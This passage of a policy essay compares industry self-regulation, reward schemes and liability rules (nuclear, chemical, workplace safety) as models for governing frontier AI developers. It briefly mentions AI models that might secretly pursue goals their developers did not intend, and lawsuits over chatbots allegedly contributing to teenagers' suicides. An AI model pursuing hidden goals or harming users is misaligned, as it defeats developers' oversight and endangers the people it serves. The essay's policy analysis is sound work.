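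In a sample of 3,278 factories between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. The average factory was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of progress. This comparison would be biased in the programme's favour if companies spread cleaner methods from one factory to another, and biased against it if Dow moved its dirtiest work from New Jersey to Louisiana. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found an average effect of roughly zero on pollution per worker, although some versions of the analysis showed increases of 7 to 9 per cent. We can therefore be fairly confident that the programme did not reduce pollution, but less confident that it increased it.

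The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that taking part made accidents less likely. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys a company's own property and makes the news, while routine emissions do neither. A programme meant to protect an industry's reputation may therefore work best at preventing the failures that most damage that reputation.

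The association later tightened the rules. By October 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), and from 2005 every participant needed independent certification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that gave his research with Lenox some of the credit for improving the programme. If the report was right, criticism from outsiders with good data helped bring about changes that the association's gentle pressure had not produced.

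### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, described how INPO worked in 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the plant and another week or two writing and reviewing a report. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They watched operators in simulator exercises and looked at maintenance, training and management. INPO paid industry salaries, so unlike most regulators it could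 hire people who knew as much as the operators.

INPO graded each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. About 40 per cent of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 had to explain the result on the spot. A plant with a 5 had to shut down, but none had received that grade since the late 1980s. At dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. One chief executive called the system "management by embarrassment" and thought it worked because chief executives have large egos (quoted by Taylor and Wolak from Joseph Rees's history of the institute).

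The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) originally sent its reports to all the utilities, but not to the public, to shame poor performers. Chief executives worried about the risks, and inspectors softened their language. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner, which its later president James Ellis thought made discussions more candid. The utilities funded INPO, and their executives sat on its board. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration did not depend on the employers it criticised, so it did not have the problem of softened language in its press releases.

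The grades also affected insurance costs. Utilities insured their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they owned jointly, which had access to the grades and charged lower premiums for plants with better grades. No utility ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and might have lost its cover.

INPO could also go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut down reactors. The two met four times a year, and INPO told the NRC about plants with serious problems.

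The best-known example is Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. In December 1984 INPO inspectors began to report serious safety problems, including workers sleeping on the job. More inspections, meetings and stern letters from INPO did not solve the problems, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan to reopen it, a panel of industry experts chosen by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Pressure from other utilities had failed for more than two years while the plant could keep running, but the company needed their approval once the plant was closed.

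### What the safety record can show

The industry's performance improved a great deal. Ellis's figures, which appear in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, compare the 1980s with 2010:

| Measure | 1980s | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum | 63% | 91% |
| Automatic shutdowns per reactor per year | About 7 | None at the average reactor |
| Workers' routine radiation exposure | Six times the 2010 level | – |

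It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because every utility belonged to it and researchers have no similar American reactors outside the programme to compare. Output had also been rising since the early 1970s. After Three Mile Island, the NRC changed its oversight, and over the following decades companies merged and some states began paying utilities more if their reactors ran reliably. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

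From the late 1990s, deregulation led utilities to sell about half of their reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices, while the rest stayed under traditional price regulation. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) found that deregulation and mergers were associated with a 10 per cent increase in operating efficiency, mostly because reactors had fewer and shorter outages. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the safety of the two groups before and after the sales. Fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions became less common at the reactors that were sold, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would cut corners. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise.

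Hausman's explanation is that outages became more expensive for the owner. Take a 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $55 per megawatt-hour and costs $15 per megawatt-hour to run, figures in line with those of Taylor and Wolak. Each day out of service costs the owner

1,000 × 24 × ($55 − $15) = $960,000

Under traditional regulation, prices covered the owner's costs, so it had less to gain from avoiding an outage.

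Neither study measures INPO's effect, because the reactors in both groups belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC. But they suggest that some of the later improvement had other causes. Hausman acknowledges that the explanation also depends on the regulator, because an unsafe reactor loses income only if it breaks down or somebody shuts it down. She could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. Taylor and Wolak worry that market prices could increase that risk. In a shortage, electricity can sell for $3,000 per megawatt-hour, so the owner of the same reactor would earn almost $3 million an hour by keeping it running despite a safety concern.

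### Why peer pressure worked better in nuclear power

King and Lenox think Responsible Care failed because nobody punished free-riders, and that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". INPO had the NRC, which could close a plant. But the two industries also differed in other ways that could explain the results:

| | Responsible Care, before certification | INPO |
|---|---|---|
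| Members | About 180 companies | 26 utilities in 2010 |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak until the late 1990s |
| Worst result of another member's accident | Bad publicity and stricter laws | Closure of every reactor |
| Who checked members' conduct | The members themselves | INPO, with separate checks by the NRC and insurers |

Chemical companies also shared exposure to one another's accidents, so this can't be the whole explanation. But the exposure was probably greater in nuclear power, because a government can close all its reactors and get electricity from other sources, while it couldn't close its whole chemical industry. Several European countries decided to close all of their reactors after the Fukushima disaster in 2011.

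Having few utilities helped, since their chief executives could all meet in one room, but each company still had a reason to free-ride. In the earlier example, a company in an industry of 26 gets back less than a fifth of what it spends on the precaution. The industry was also less concentrated when INPO was establishing itself, with 45 operators as late as 1995.

Weak competition made it easier for utilities to lend each other staff and share their methods. Hausman's results suggest that safety did not suffer when reactors began to sell power in competitive markets, but this competition was mild. The owner of one reactor gains little if another performs badly, whereas a chemical company can take a rival's customers.

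Other industries provide some evidence that regulators matter. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked on offshore oil and gas rigs was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. The oil spill commission blamed differences in safety culture and regulation. American regulators had relied on standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbied against stricter rules. One industry representative told the commission that these standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". In finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission began a voluntary programme in 2004 that let large investment banks assess their own risks. Its chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed".

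Peach Bottom is the most useful single case because the rival explanations, low competition and shared exposure to accidents, cannot account for what changed. Both conditions already applied to Philadelphia Electric, yet it resisted INPO until the NRC closed the plant. The case suggests, but does not prove, that peer pressure needed a regulator's backing. INPO also made the NRC more effective, because INPO's inspectors knew the plants well and other utilities did not want to protect a company that endangered them all.

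### Could AI companies police each other?

There are only a few leading AI developers. With five companies, each would get back the full $2 million cost of the precaution in the earlier example. But the example assumes that an accident hurts every company equally, and an AI company could win customers from the rival that had the accident. People may also come to see AI as too useful to give up, in which case the companies would not fear a general shutdown. Taylor and Wolak make a similar point about banks, which have less reason to police each other because the economy cannot do without them.

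Peer inspection would be difficult for AI companies because they compete so fiercely. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn how a rival trains its models. The oil spill commission quotes the head of the federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling warning of a similar problem in the oil industry, where technology varied more than in nuclear power. Independent auditors would reduce the problem, but they would not create the same peer pressure. AI also changes faster than reactors, and a developer may release several models in the two years between INPO inspections.

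Foreign rivals make self-regulation harder for American AI companies than it was for American nuclear utilities. An American industry body could not threaten a Chinese developer outside it with expulsion or embarrassment, but an accident at that developer could still damage the American members' reputations. Members might also refuse to slow down if they expected Chinese companies to catch up.

Antitrust law limits what members of a trade association can do to each other. King and Lenox give it as one reason these associations rarely impose explicit penalties. Oil executives wanted assurances that joint safety work would not lead to antitrust claims. An agreement between leading AI companies to delay their releases, or to cut off a developer that skipped its tests, could look like an attempt to restrict competition. An independent body that set testing standards open to all developers would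 probably be easier to defend.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which works on safety and common standards. It is unclear whether the Forum has ever criticised or sanctioned a member. If it has done so privately, as INPO does, outsiders might never know.

Three of its founders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now want a stronger body. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that the three were working on one to set standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They hope to launch it by early 2027 under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify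 outside auditors. The Chinese journalist 李 adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that it would specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, some of which they have since weakened.

The new body is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA can fine brokers or ban them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The AI companies have not said what powers their body would have, and they plan to start without government oversight. They originally wanted federal involvement, but a draft White House order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new rules.

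Membership is another weakness. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, and that some people in the industry fear the body could become a barrier to new competitors. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said companies and policymakers sometimes set up organisations just to respond to public concern.

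At the end of September, a wider group, including Meta and xAI, signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A moral obligation binds a company to a promise, much as the Responsible Care codes did, but doesn't establish who will act if the company breaks it.

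The new body could gain some leverage from California's SB 53 by reporting to the state any member that broke its published safety framework, as INPO reports dangerous plants to the NRC. But the law's maximum fine is only $1 million per violation, about what the owner of a large reactor loses each day that the NRC keeps it closed.

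## Rewards for safe conduct: recognition, contracts, tax credits and legal protection

The standards body that the leading AI companies are planning may not have the power to impose penalties, but a reward needs only somebody willing to provide it. In the race models, rewards also carried less risk of over-regulation than punishment did. But companies will tend to earn rewards in the cheapest way the rules allow, which may not make them safer.

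Rewards can give a company recognition, money, speed, access or legal protection. The legal protection is often a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some penalties or lawsuits if it follows specified practices.

| Reward | Who pays | What somebody must verify | How to collect it without being safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour, such as an award | Whoever assesses the applicants | That the company is better than its peers | Report fewer accidents |
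| Money, such as a tax credit or contract | Taxpayers | That the money led to extra safety work | Relabel ordinary research as safety research |
| Speed or access, such as faster approval | Regulators, and rivals who wait longer | That the company did the work that earns it | Claim for work finished years ago |
| Legal protection | Injured people who lose compensation, or the state, which loses fines | That the company follows its written policy | Write the policy and ignore it |

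### Honouring safe workplaces

OSHA, the workplace-safety agency that shamed the worst employers in press releases, has also honoured good ones since 1982 through its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP). A workplace that qualifies may fly a VPP flag and is listed on the agency's website. OSHA also exempts it from routine inspections, but still inspects after a death, a serious injury or a complaint. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) cites the programme as evidence that recognition works, because members' injury rates are about 50 per cent below their industries' averages.

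The admission rules could produce that figure even if the programme did nothing. To join at the top level, a workplace's three-year average injury rate must be below its industry's national rate for at least one of those years. Small employers may use their best three of the last four years. Suppose nine workplaces have injury rates of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, for an average of 5. If a programme admitted only the four below that average, its members' mean rate would be 2.5, or 50 per cent below average, on the day they joined.

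The reported rates are also unreliable. In *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared them with OSHA's own findings and found that the two differed at 35 per cent of the sampled sites with data. One site had reported a rate of zero, but OSHA found a rate of 1.7 when it visited. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's injury limits to press workers not to report injuries. Rewarding AI companies for having few reported incidents could create the same pressure not to report them.

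OSHA rarely withdrew the honour. GAO identified 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008, and OSHA had let 17 of them stay in the programme until their next scheduled review. One of the 17 had three fatal accidents. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found that 236 of 1,834 members, or 13 per cent, had above-average injury rates or citations for serious, wilful or repeat violations. The rules allowed a site with high injury rates to remain for up to six years. OSHA replied that injury rates were only one of many factors, and that the vast majority of members had exemplary safety systems.

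OSHA may have been lenient partly because it wanted the programme to grow. It gave its regional offices yearly targets for new members, and membership rose from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. Coglianese and Nash report in *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition* that the four regions with records approved between 83 and 99 per cent of applications. Leniency may not be the only reason for these high rates, since applying takes about 200 hours, which may have put off weak candidates, and OSHA lets unsuitable ones withdraw. It is harder to excuse OSHA for expelling only 31 sites in 33 years and asking only another 13 to leave because of their injury rates.

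VPP may still have made some workplaces safer, since an employer might fix hazards to qualify. But OSHA had never compared members with similar workplaces outside the programme. It hired the polling company Gallup to study the programme's effects, but only 34 per cent of sites completed the questionnaire and nobody checked their answers. After the 2009 audit, according to GAO, OSHA told its regional offices to document their decisions and follow up discrepancies in injury data. Those changes make it easier to remove bad members but don't show whether membership improves safety.

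### Were the members already better?

In 2000 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) copied the VPP model in a programme called Performance Track, which gave plaques, flags and fewer routine inspections to factories that promised to do more than environmental law required. Self-selection makes such a programme hard to judge, because firms that volunteer may already differ from other firms before they join.

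Coglianese and Nash looked for those differences by matching five members with five factories that had never applied but were similar in industry, size, compliance record and local population. They then interviewed the environmental managers. All ten factories had clean compliance records for at least two years, and toxic releases had fallen at nine of them. The members differed in that their bosses valued government recognition and their managers wanted others to see them as environmentally conscious. Coglianese and Nash call such firms "extroverted". Five pairs are too few to rule out a modest difference in performance, but a survey of 3,947 facilities supported the same conclusion.

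EPA's inspector general made a rougher comparison with industry averages and found that 22 of 27 members released less toxic material than average. EPA took this as proof that members led their industries, but 13 of 35 members had more compliance problems than average. EPA could not have reliably identified the leaders, because it collected detailed information only from factories that applied. It ended the programme in 2009.

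A safety award for AI companies could have the same weakness. The developer that publishes the most about safety and applies for every award may be the most careful, or it may just care most about being noticed. Judges would need comparable information about developers that didn't apply.

EPA's 33/50 programme provides better data, because factories had to report their toxic releases whether or not they took part. In 1991 the agency began asking companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. Roughly 1,300 companies agreed, in return for little more than certificates and good publicity. EPA announced that it had reached the 50 per cent target a year early, but it measured the cuts from 1988, so reductions that companies made before the programme began also counted.

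Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied 2,034 factories belonging to 197 participating companies. A company received recognition even if only one of its factories made a commitment, so some factories had committed and others had not. Releases fell over the period, but a factory's commitment was not associated with the fall. If joining led a company to clean up all its factories, this comparison would not detect the effect, because the committed factories would look no better than the rest.

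*Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* reached the opposite conclusion, that participating factories cut their releases significantly faster. Vidovic and Khanna explain that an earlier version of that analysis also included factories whose parent companies had never joined. Including them can reveal an improvement across a whole company, but it can also make existing differences between companies look like effects of the programme. The evidence on 33/50 is therefore mixed, and the fall in pollution that EPA celebrated is a poor measure of what the programme achieved.

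More generous rewards may not attract many more firms. An agency will face criticism if it gives a valuable reward to a firm that turns out not to deserve it, so it sets stricter entry requirements. Coglianese and Nash found that EPA programmes with stricter requirements had fewer members, even though they offered more. Performance Track attracted 783 facilities in total. VPP covers about 2,220 of America's 8 million workplaces, or roughly 0.03 per cent. Low numbers would matter less in AI, where a government could assess every leading developer closely, but it would still need to offer something those developers wanted.

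### Speed as a reward

The United States uses faster drug reviews as a reward. Since 2007, a company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease has been able to earn a priority review voucher. The voucher entitles its holder to a faster review of another drug, with a target of about six months instead of ten. The company can sell the voucher or use it for a profitable drug of its own.

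The original rules rewarded approval in the United States, even if the drug had long been available elsewhere. In 2014 Knight Therapeutics earned a voucher for miltefosine, which doctors in other countries had used for about a decade to treat the parasitic disease leishmaniasis. Knight sold the voucher to Gilead for $125 million. Congress later required applicants to have done new clinical research.

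An AI developer might value quicker security clearances or early access to chips just as highly. But a drug company earns a voucher only after a regulator has approved its medicine as safe and effective. Governments have no equivalent approval process for AI safety research, so they would have to define success as well as choose the reward.

### The case for "catalytic regulation"

Arbel, a law professor, proposes a package of rewards for AI safety that he calls catalytic regulation. It includes tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy certified AI systems. Under an "AI Safety Charter", developers that led on safety would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. A presidential medal would go to about three organisations a year.

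Arbel's main argument is political. The federal government opposes most new AI rules because it fears falling behind China, and the industry lobbies hard against them. Rewards impose no compliance costs and don't require any senator to argue for restricting American companies. Arbel also thinks they could make later rules better. Nobody yet knows in detail what a good AI safety law should require, and subsidised research could help find out. Courts might then treat the best practices as the standard of reasonable care.

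Leading developers already have plenty of money, but Arbel argues that a tax credit could change which project gets the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. He says OpenAI promised a safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured, then gave it only 1 or 2 per cent. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate in *Racing to Safety* that AI companies spend tens or hundreds of dollars on capabilities for every dollar they spend on safety. If that is right, moving a small share of a developer's budget from capabilities to safety could greatly increase its safety work.

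The model for the credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised research on rare diseases and preceded the approval of hundreds of drugs. The law also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so its record doesn't show what a tax credit alone would have achieved.

The political argument is weaker for the complete plan than for its rewards alone. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. An earlier draft, which the tax scholar Narotzki reviewed, also included escalating tax surcharges. Companies would probably lobby against these penalties, as they do against others. But without them, a developer could keep the tax credit even after releasing something dangerous.

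Certification is also difficult because, as Arbel admits, nobody has a full set of criteria for a safe AI system. Arbel suggests starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year. The customer credit is modelled on rebates for efficient appliances, but a meter can measure a refrigerator's electricity use, while no comparable instrument shows whether an AI model is secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Scores on many safety benchmarks also rise as models become more capable, so a developer might qualify just by building a more powerful model.

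Arbel replies that rich companies would be irrational to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy into ordinary research. But they wouldn't need such schemes, because their accountants could classify commercially useful projects, such as research on human feedback, as safety work. Narotzki notes that tax officials may lack the expertise to tell the difference.

The medal might be harder to win without deserving it, because Arbel would require winners to publish certain practices or tools, which other researchers could then test. This makes an award for a specific discovery easier to judge than one for being a careful company, which was closer to what VPP tried to reward.

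### What an extra dollar of safety work costs

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology policy group, has proposed a more detailed version of the tax credit. Its *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) would let developers claim a credit worth 25 per cent of qualifying spending in eight areas, from security against attackers to "human-AI collaboration". They would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish their findings and maintain a public safety framework. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

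The cost of such a credit depends mostly on how much the company would have spent without it. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on qualifying work and receives $25 million. If it would have spent $80 million anyway, taxpayers have paid $25 million for $20 million of additional work, or $1.25 for each extra dollar. In general,

cost per extra dollar = credit rate ÷ (1 − share that the company would have spent anyway)

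| Share spent anyway | Extra safety work | Cost to taxpayers per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 million | $0.25 |
| 50% | $50 million | $0.50 |
| 75% | $25 million | $1.00 |
| 80% | $20 million | $1.25 |
| 95% | $5 million | $5.00 |

Once the share passes 75 per cent, the government could pay for more safety research by funding it directly. Direct funding may still be the worse choice if outside researchers lack access to the most advanced models. The table counts all the extra spending as real safety work. If half of it is relabelled product research, each cost doubles.

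The requirement to spend more than last year is supposed to prevent the government from subsidising existing work, but it only partly succeeds. In an example from Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a developer with $40 million of qualifying spending receives 25 per cent of the whole amount, or $10 million. If it had spent $39 million the year before, a $1 million increase would have been enough to qualify for the full $10 million. A fast-growing company might meet the condition without changing its plans.

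The government could pay the credit only on the increase, which in this case would cost $250,000. But each extra dollar spent this year would raise next year's baseline. A company that expected to keep increasing its budget would gain 25 cents now and lose 25 cents a year later, so it would have little reason to increase its spending faster. A baseline that didn't depend on the company's own recent spending would avoid this problem, though officials would have to choose it carefully.

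Haykel also leaves the value of the credit unclear. He describes the $10 million as income on which the developer would pay no tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, that would save the developer $2.1 million, whereas an ordinary $10 million credit would cut its tax bill by the full amount. A company making a loss might owe no tax, so Haykel suggests that the government could pay such companies in cash or let them sell their credits.

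California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which is one of the conditions for the credit. A federal credit would therefore partly reward them for obeying state law.

Congress has not adopted the idea. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group was asking Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package. The package became law in July 2025 without it, and Arbel was still arguing for a safety credit in April 2026.

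### What AI developers can collect in late 2026

The clearest existing rewards are for companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission says that signatories that use the code to show they comply with the AI Act will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove it another way. It has also said it will focus enforcement against signatories on whether they follow the code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this advantage for the duties the chapter covers.

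Companies that don't sign the code can expect "a larger number of requests for information and requests for access", according to guidance quoted by the law firm Skadden (2025). PYMNTS reported that the Commission may also count commitments under the code in a company's favour when it sets a fine. That benefit became more valuable in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

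Signing the code does not exempt a company from scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that received the Commission's requests for information in October, had both signed it. It is too early to know whether signatories will pay smaller fines. The code has attracted most of the leading developers, which VPP and Performance Track never did in their industries. This is probably because the AI Act's underlying duties apply to companies whether or not they sign.

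In the United States, government contracts have so far done little to reward safety. A July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Arbel cites the government's later dispute with Anthropic as proof that federal purchasing matters even to leading developers. But the government used its buying power in that dispute against Anthropic's safeguards, so whether a procurement preference rewards safety depends on the priorities of the officials who apply it.

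States may be freer to try this. The White House wants to override many state AI laws, but its plans would exempt state procurement, according to KPMG. A state could therefore buy AI systems only from developers that allow outside testing. Its contracts would be worth much less than federal ones, but several large states acting together could offer a substantial market.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, includes a limited safe harbour. The act bans certain intentional misuses of AI and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties, but a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised risk-management framework. This gives companies a reason to look for problems, unlike VPP, which gave them a reason to report few injuries. The defence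 applies only to penalties under the act and does not stop an injured person from suing under other laws.

California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed much broader protection. State-approved private bodies would certify AI systems, and certified developers would gain a defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This could encourage developers to accept outside inspection. But if the inspectors competed for customers, developers could choose the least demanding one, and people harmed by a certified system might have to bear the loss themselves. The defence would also matter little to a developer that didn't expect to lose such lawsuits.

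## Liability and insurance: making companies pay for harm

Liability may be the main financial penalty for a company that harms strangers, because investors hardly react to such harm beyond its legal cost. How much liability changes a company's conduct depends on which rule the courts apply and whether the company can afford the damages.

### What a precaution is worth to the company

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 3% chance of causing an accident that would cost strangers $2 billion. Extra testing would cost $20 million and reduce the chance to 1%. On average, the testing would prevent $40 million of harm (2% × $2 billion), twice what it costs. Without liability, the developer saves $20 million by skipping the testing.

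Under negligence, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care. American lawyers often explain this with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. A developer that skips the $20 million of testing will therefore have to pay for any accident, at an expected cost of 3% × $2 billion = $60 million. If it does the testing, it owes nothing even if an accident happens.

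Under strict liability, the developer pays for the accident whether or not it tested. Testing costs it $20 million plus 1% × $2 billion, or $40 million, and skipping the test still costs $60 million. A rational developer tests under both rules.

The rules differ in who bears the $20 million of expected harm that remains after testing. Under negligence, the victims do. If the release would earn the developer $30 million before these costs, the developer makes $10 million and goes ahead. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million, so it waits until it can make the model safer. Waiting is the right result if the $30 million is all the good the release would do. But if users would also gain $50 million that the developer couldn't charge them for, strict liability has blocked a release whose benefits exceed its costs.

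Strict liability also encourages precautions that courts rarely examine. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares AI with driving. After a crash, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether a lighter car would have been safer for everyone else. Similarly, LawAI expects courts to ask whether an AI company used established safety practices, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. If a different training method would cost $5 million and reduce expected harm by $10 million, but no court would ask about it, a developer would have no reason to use it under negligence. Under strict liability, using it would save the developer $5 million.

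### When the company cannot pay

These sums assume that the developer could find $2 billion. If it has only $500 million, that is the most it can lose, and its victims go without the rest. The table shows the developer's expected costs, in millions of dollars, with and without the testing:

| What the developer can pay | Negligence, with testing | Negligence, without | Strict liability, with testing | Strict liability, without |
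|---|---|---|---|---|
| All $2 billion | 20 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| $800 million | 20 | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| $500 million | 20 | 15 | 25 | 15 |

With $500 million, the developer skips the testing under either rule. This is the judgment-proof problem, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in a 1986 article of that name. Under strict liability, a precaution pays only if

cost of precaution < reduction in risk × (the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

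so this developer needs more than $1 billion before testing is worthwhile.

If the developer has $800 million, it does the testing under negligence but skips it under strict liability. Testing frees it from all liability under negligence, while under strict liability it could spend $20 million on testing and still lose everything. Negligence loses this advantage if courts often fail to notice missing tests. If they noticed only half the time, skipping the test would cost the developer an expected $12 million, less than the $20 million for testing, so it would skip.

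Catastrophes make the problem much worse. A company worth $1 trillion might have a model that could cause $10 trillion of damage. A $200 million safety measure that lowered the probability of that damage by one in 10,000 would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but it would reduce the company's own expected loss by at most $100 million, which is less than the measure costs. Even $100 million is a generous estimate, because most of an AI company's value is future profit that investors expect, and much of it would vanish after a catastrophe. The larger the disaster, the smaller the share of the harm the company would bear, and the worst disasters might leave no court to hear the claims.

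### What liability did to other industries

Workers' compensation is the best-known case in which making companies pay seems to have improved safety. From the 1910s, American states required employers to compensate injured workers regardless of fault. Large employers pay insurance premiums that depend on their own injury records, so a safer factory costs less to insure. In *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks* (1990), the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that workplace deaths would be about a third higher without the system. In coal mining, however, Price Fishback found in 1987 that fatal accidents had increased when states made employers liable. Mine owners could not easily supervise miners scattered underground, and may have found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to prevent them.

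Liability can push companies to stop making a useful product, as it did with vaccines. By the mid-1980s, American families were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of its three domestic makers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine, according to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Many of the suits blamed the vaccine for brain damage, a link that later research mostly failed to support. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault.

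Medical implants are a closer parallel to AI, because the companies that withdrew supplied a general-purpose material. After patients sued over faulty jaw and breast implants around 1990, large chemical companies stopped selling polymers to implant makers. They earned very little from these sales but could face large legal bills even when they won. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found that patenting of new implants fell by roughly a third relative to other medical devices. An AI developer whose model is used in thousands of other companies' products is in a similar position, but it often earns much more from those companies and has more control over how its product behaves.

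Holding manufacturers liable can also make users less careful. Since 1994, Americans have generally been unable to sue the manufacturer of a small aircraft over a crash once the aircraft is 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that the end of this liability was associated with a 13.6 per cent fall in the probability of an accident. Owners flew less at night, retired old planes and took more precautions. This matters for AI because an agent's behaviour depends partly on the person or company that gives it instructions and access.

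### Is liability needed if markets and regulators already work?

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that lawsuits may do more harm than good for widely sold products. A car maker already loses customers if its cars get a reputation for crashing, and regulators already set safety standards, so liability may add little safety. For each dollar victims receive, about another dollar goes to legal and administrative costs. Many victims also have insurance that would cover some of their losses anyway.

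John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that evidence from a few industries could not support such a sweeping conclusion. They pointed out that regulators miss hazards that lawsuits later expose, and argued that injured people are entitled to hold the company responsible even if this deters nobody.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument is fairly strong for AI harm to business customers, who can switch suppliers or negotiate a better contract. It is weak for harm to third parties, because customers have little reason to leave over it and regulators have only just begun to police it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, makes a similar distinction in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. He is more concerned with harm to third parties than with how AI companies serve their own customers, for instance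 through AI doctors.

### Lawsuits against chatbot makers

The leading injury cases so far concern harm to users. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed Megan Garcia to pursue product liability claims over the suicide of her 14-year-old son against Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters. The company had argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but the judge was not prepared to accept that argument at that stage. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle the case and several others, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

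OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and public nuisance, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). One is from the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described AI cases in October as heading towards juries and in the discovery stage, when each side must hand over documents.

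Both companies changed their products during these lawsuits. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the 16-year-old's parents sued. Journalists and regulators were demanding similar changes, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason.

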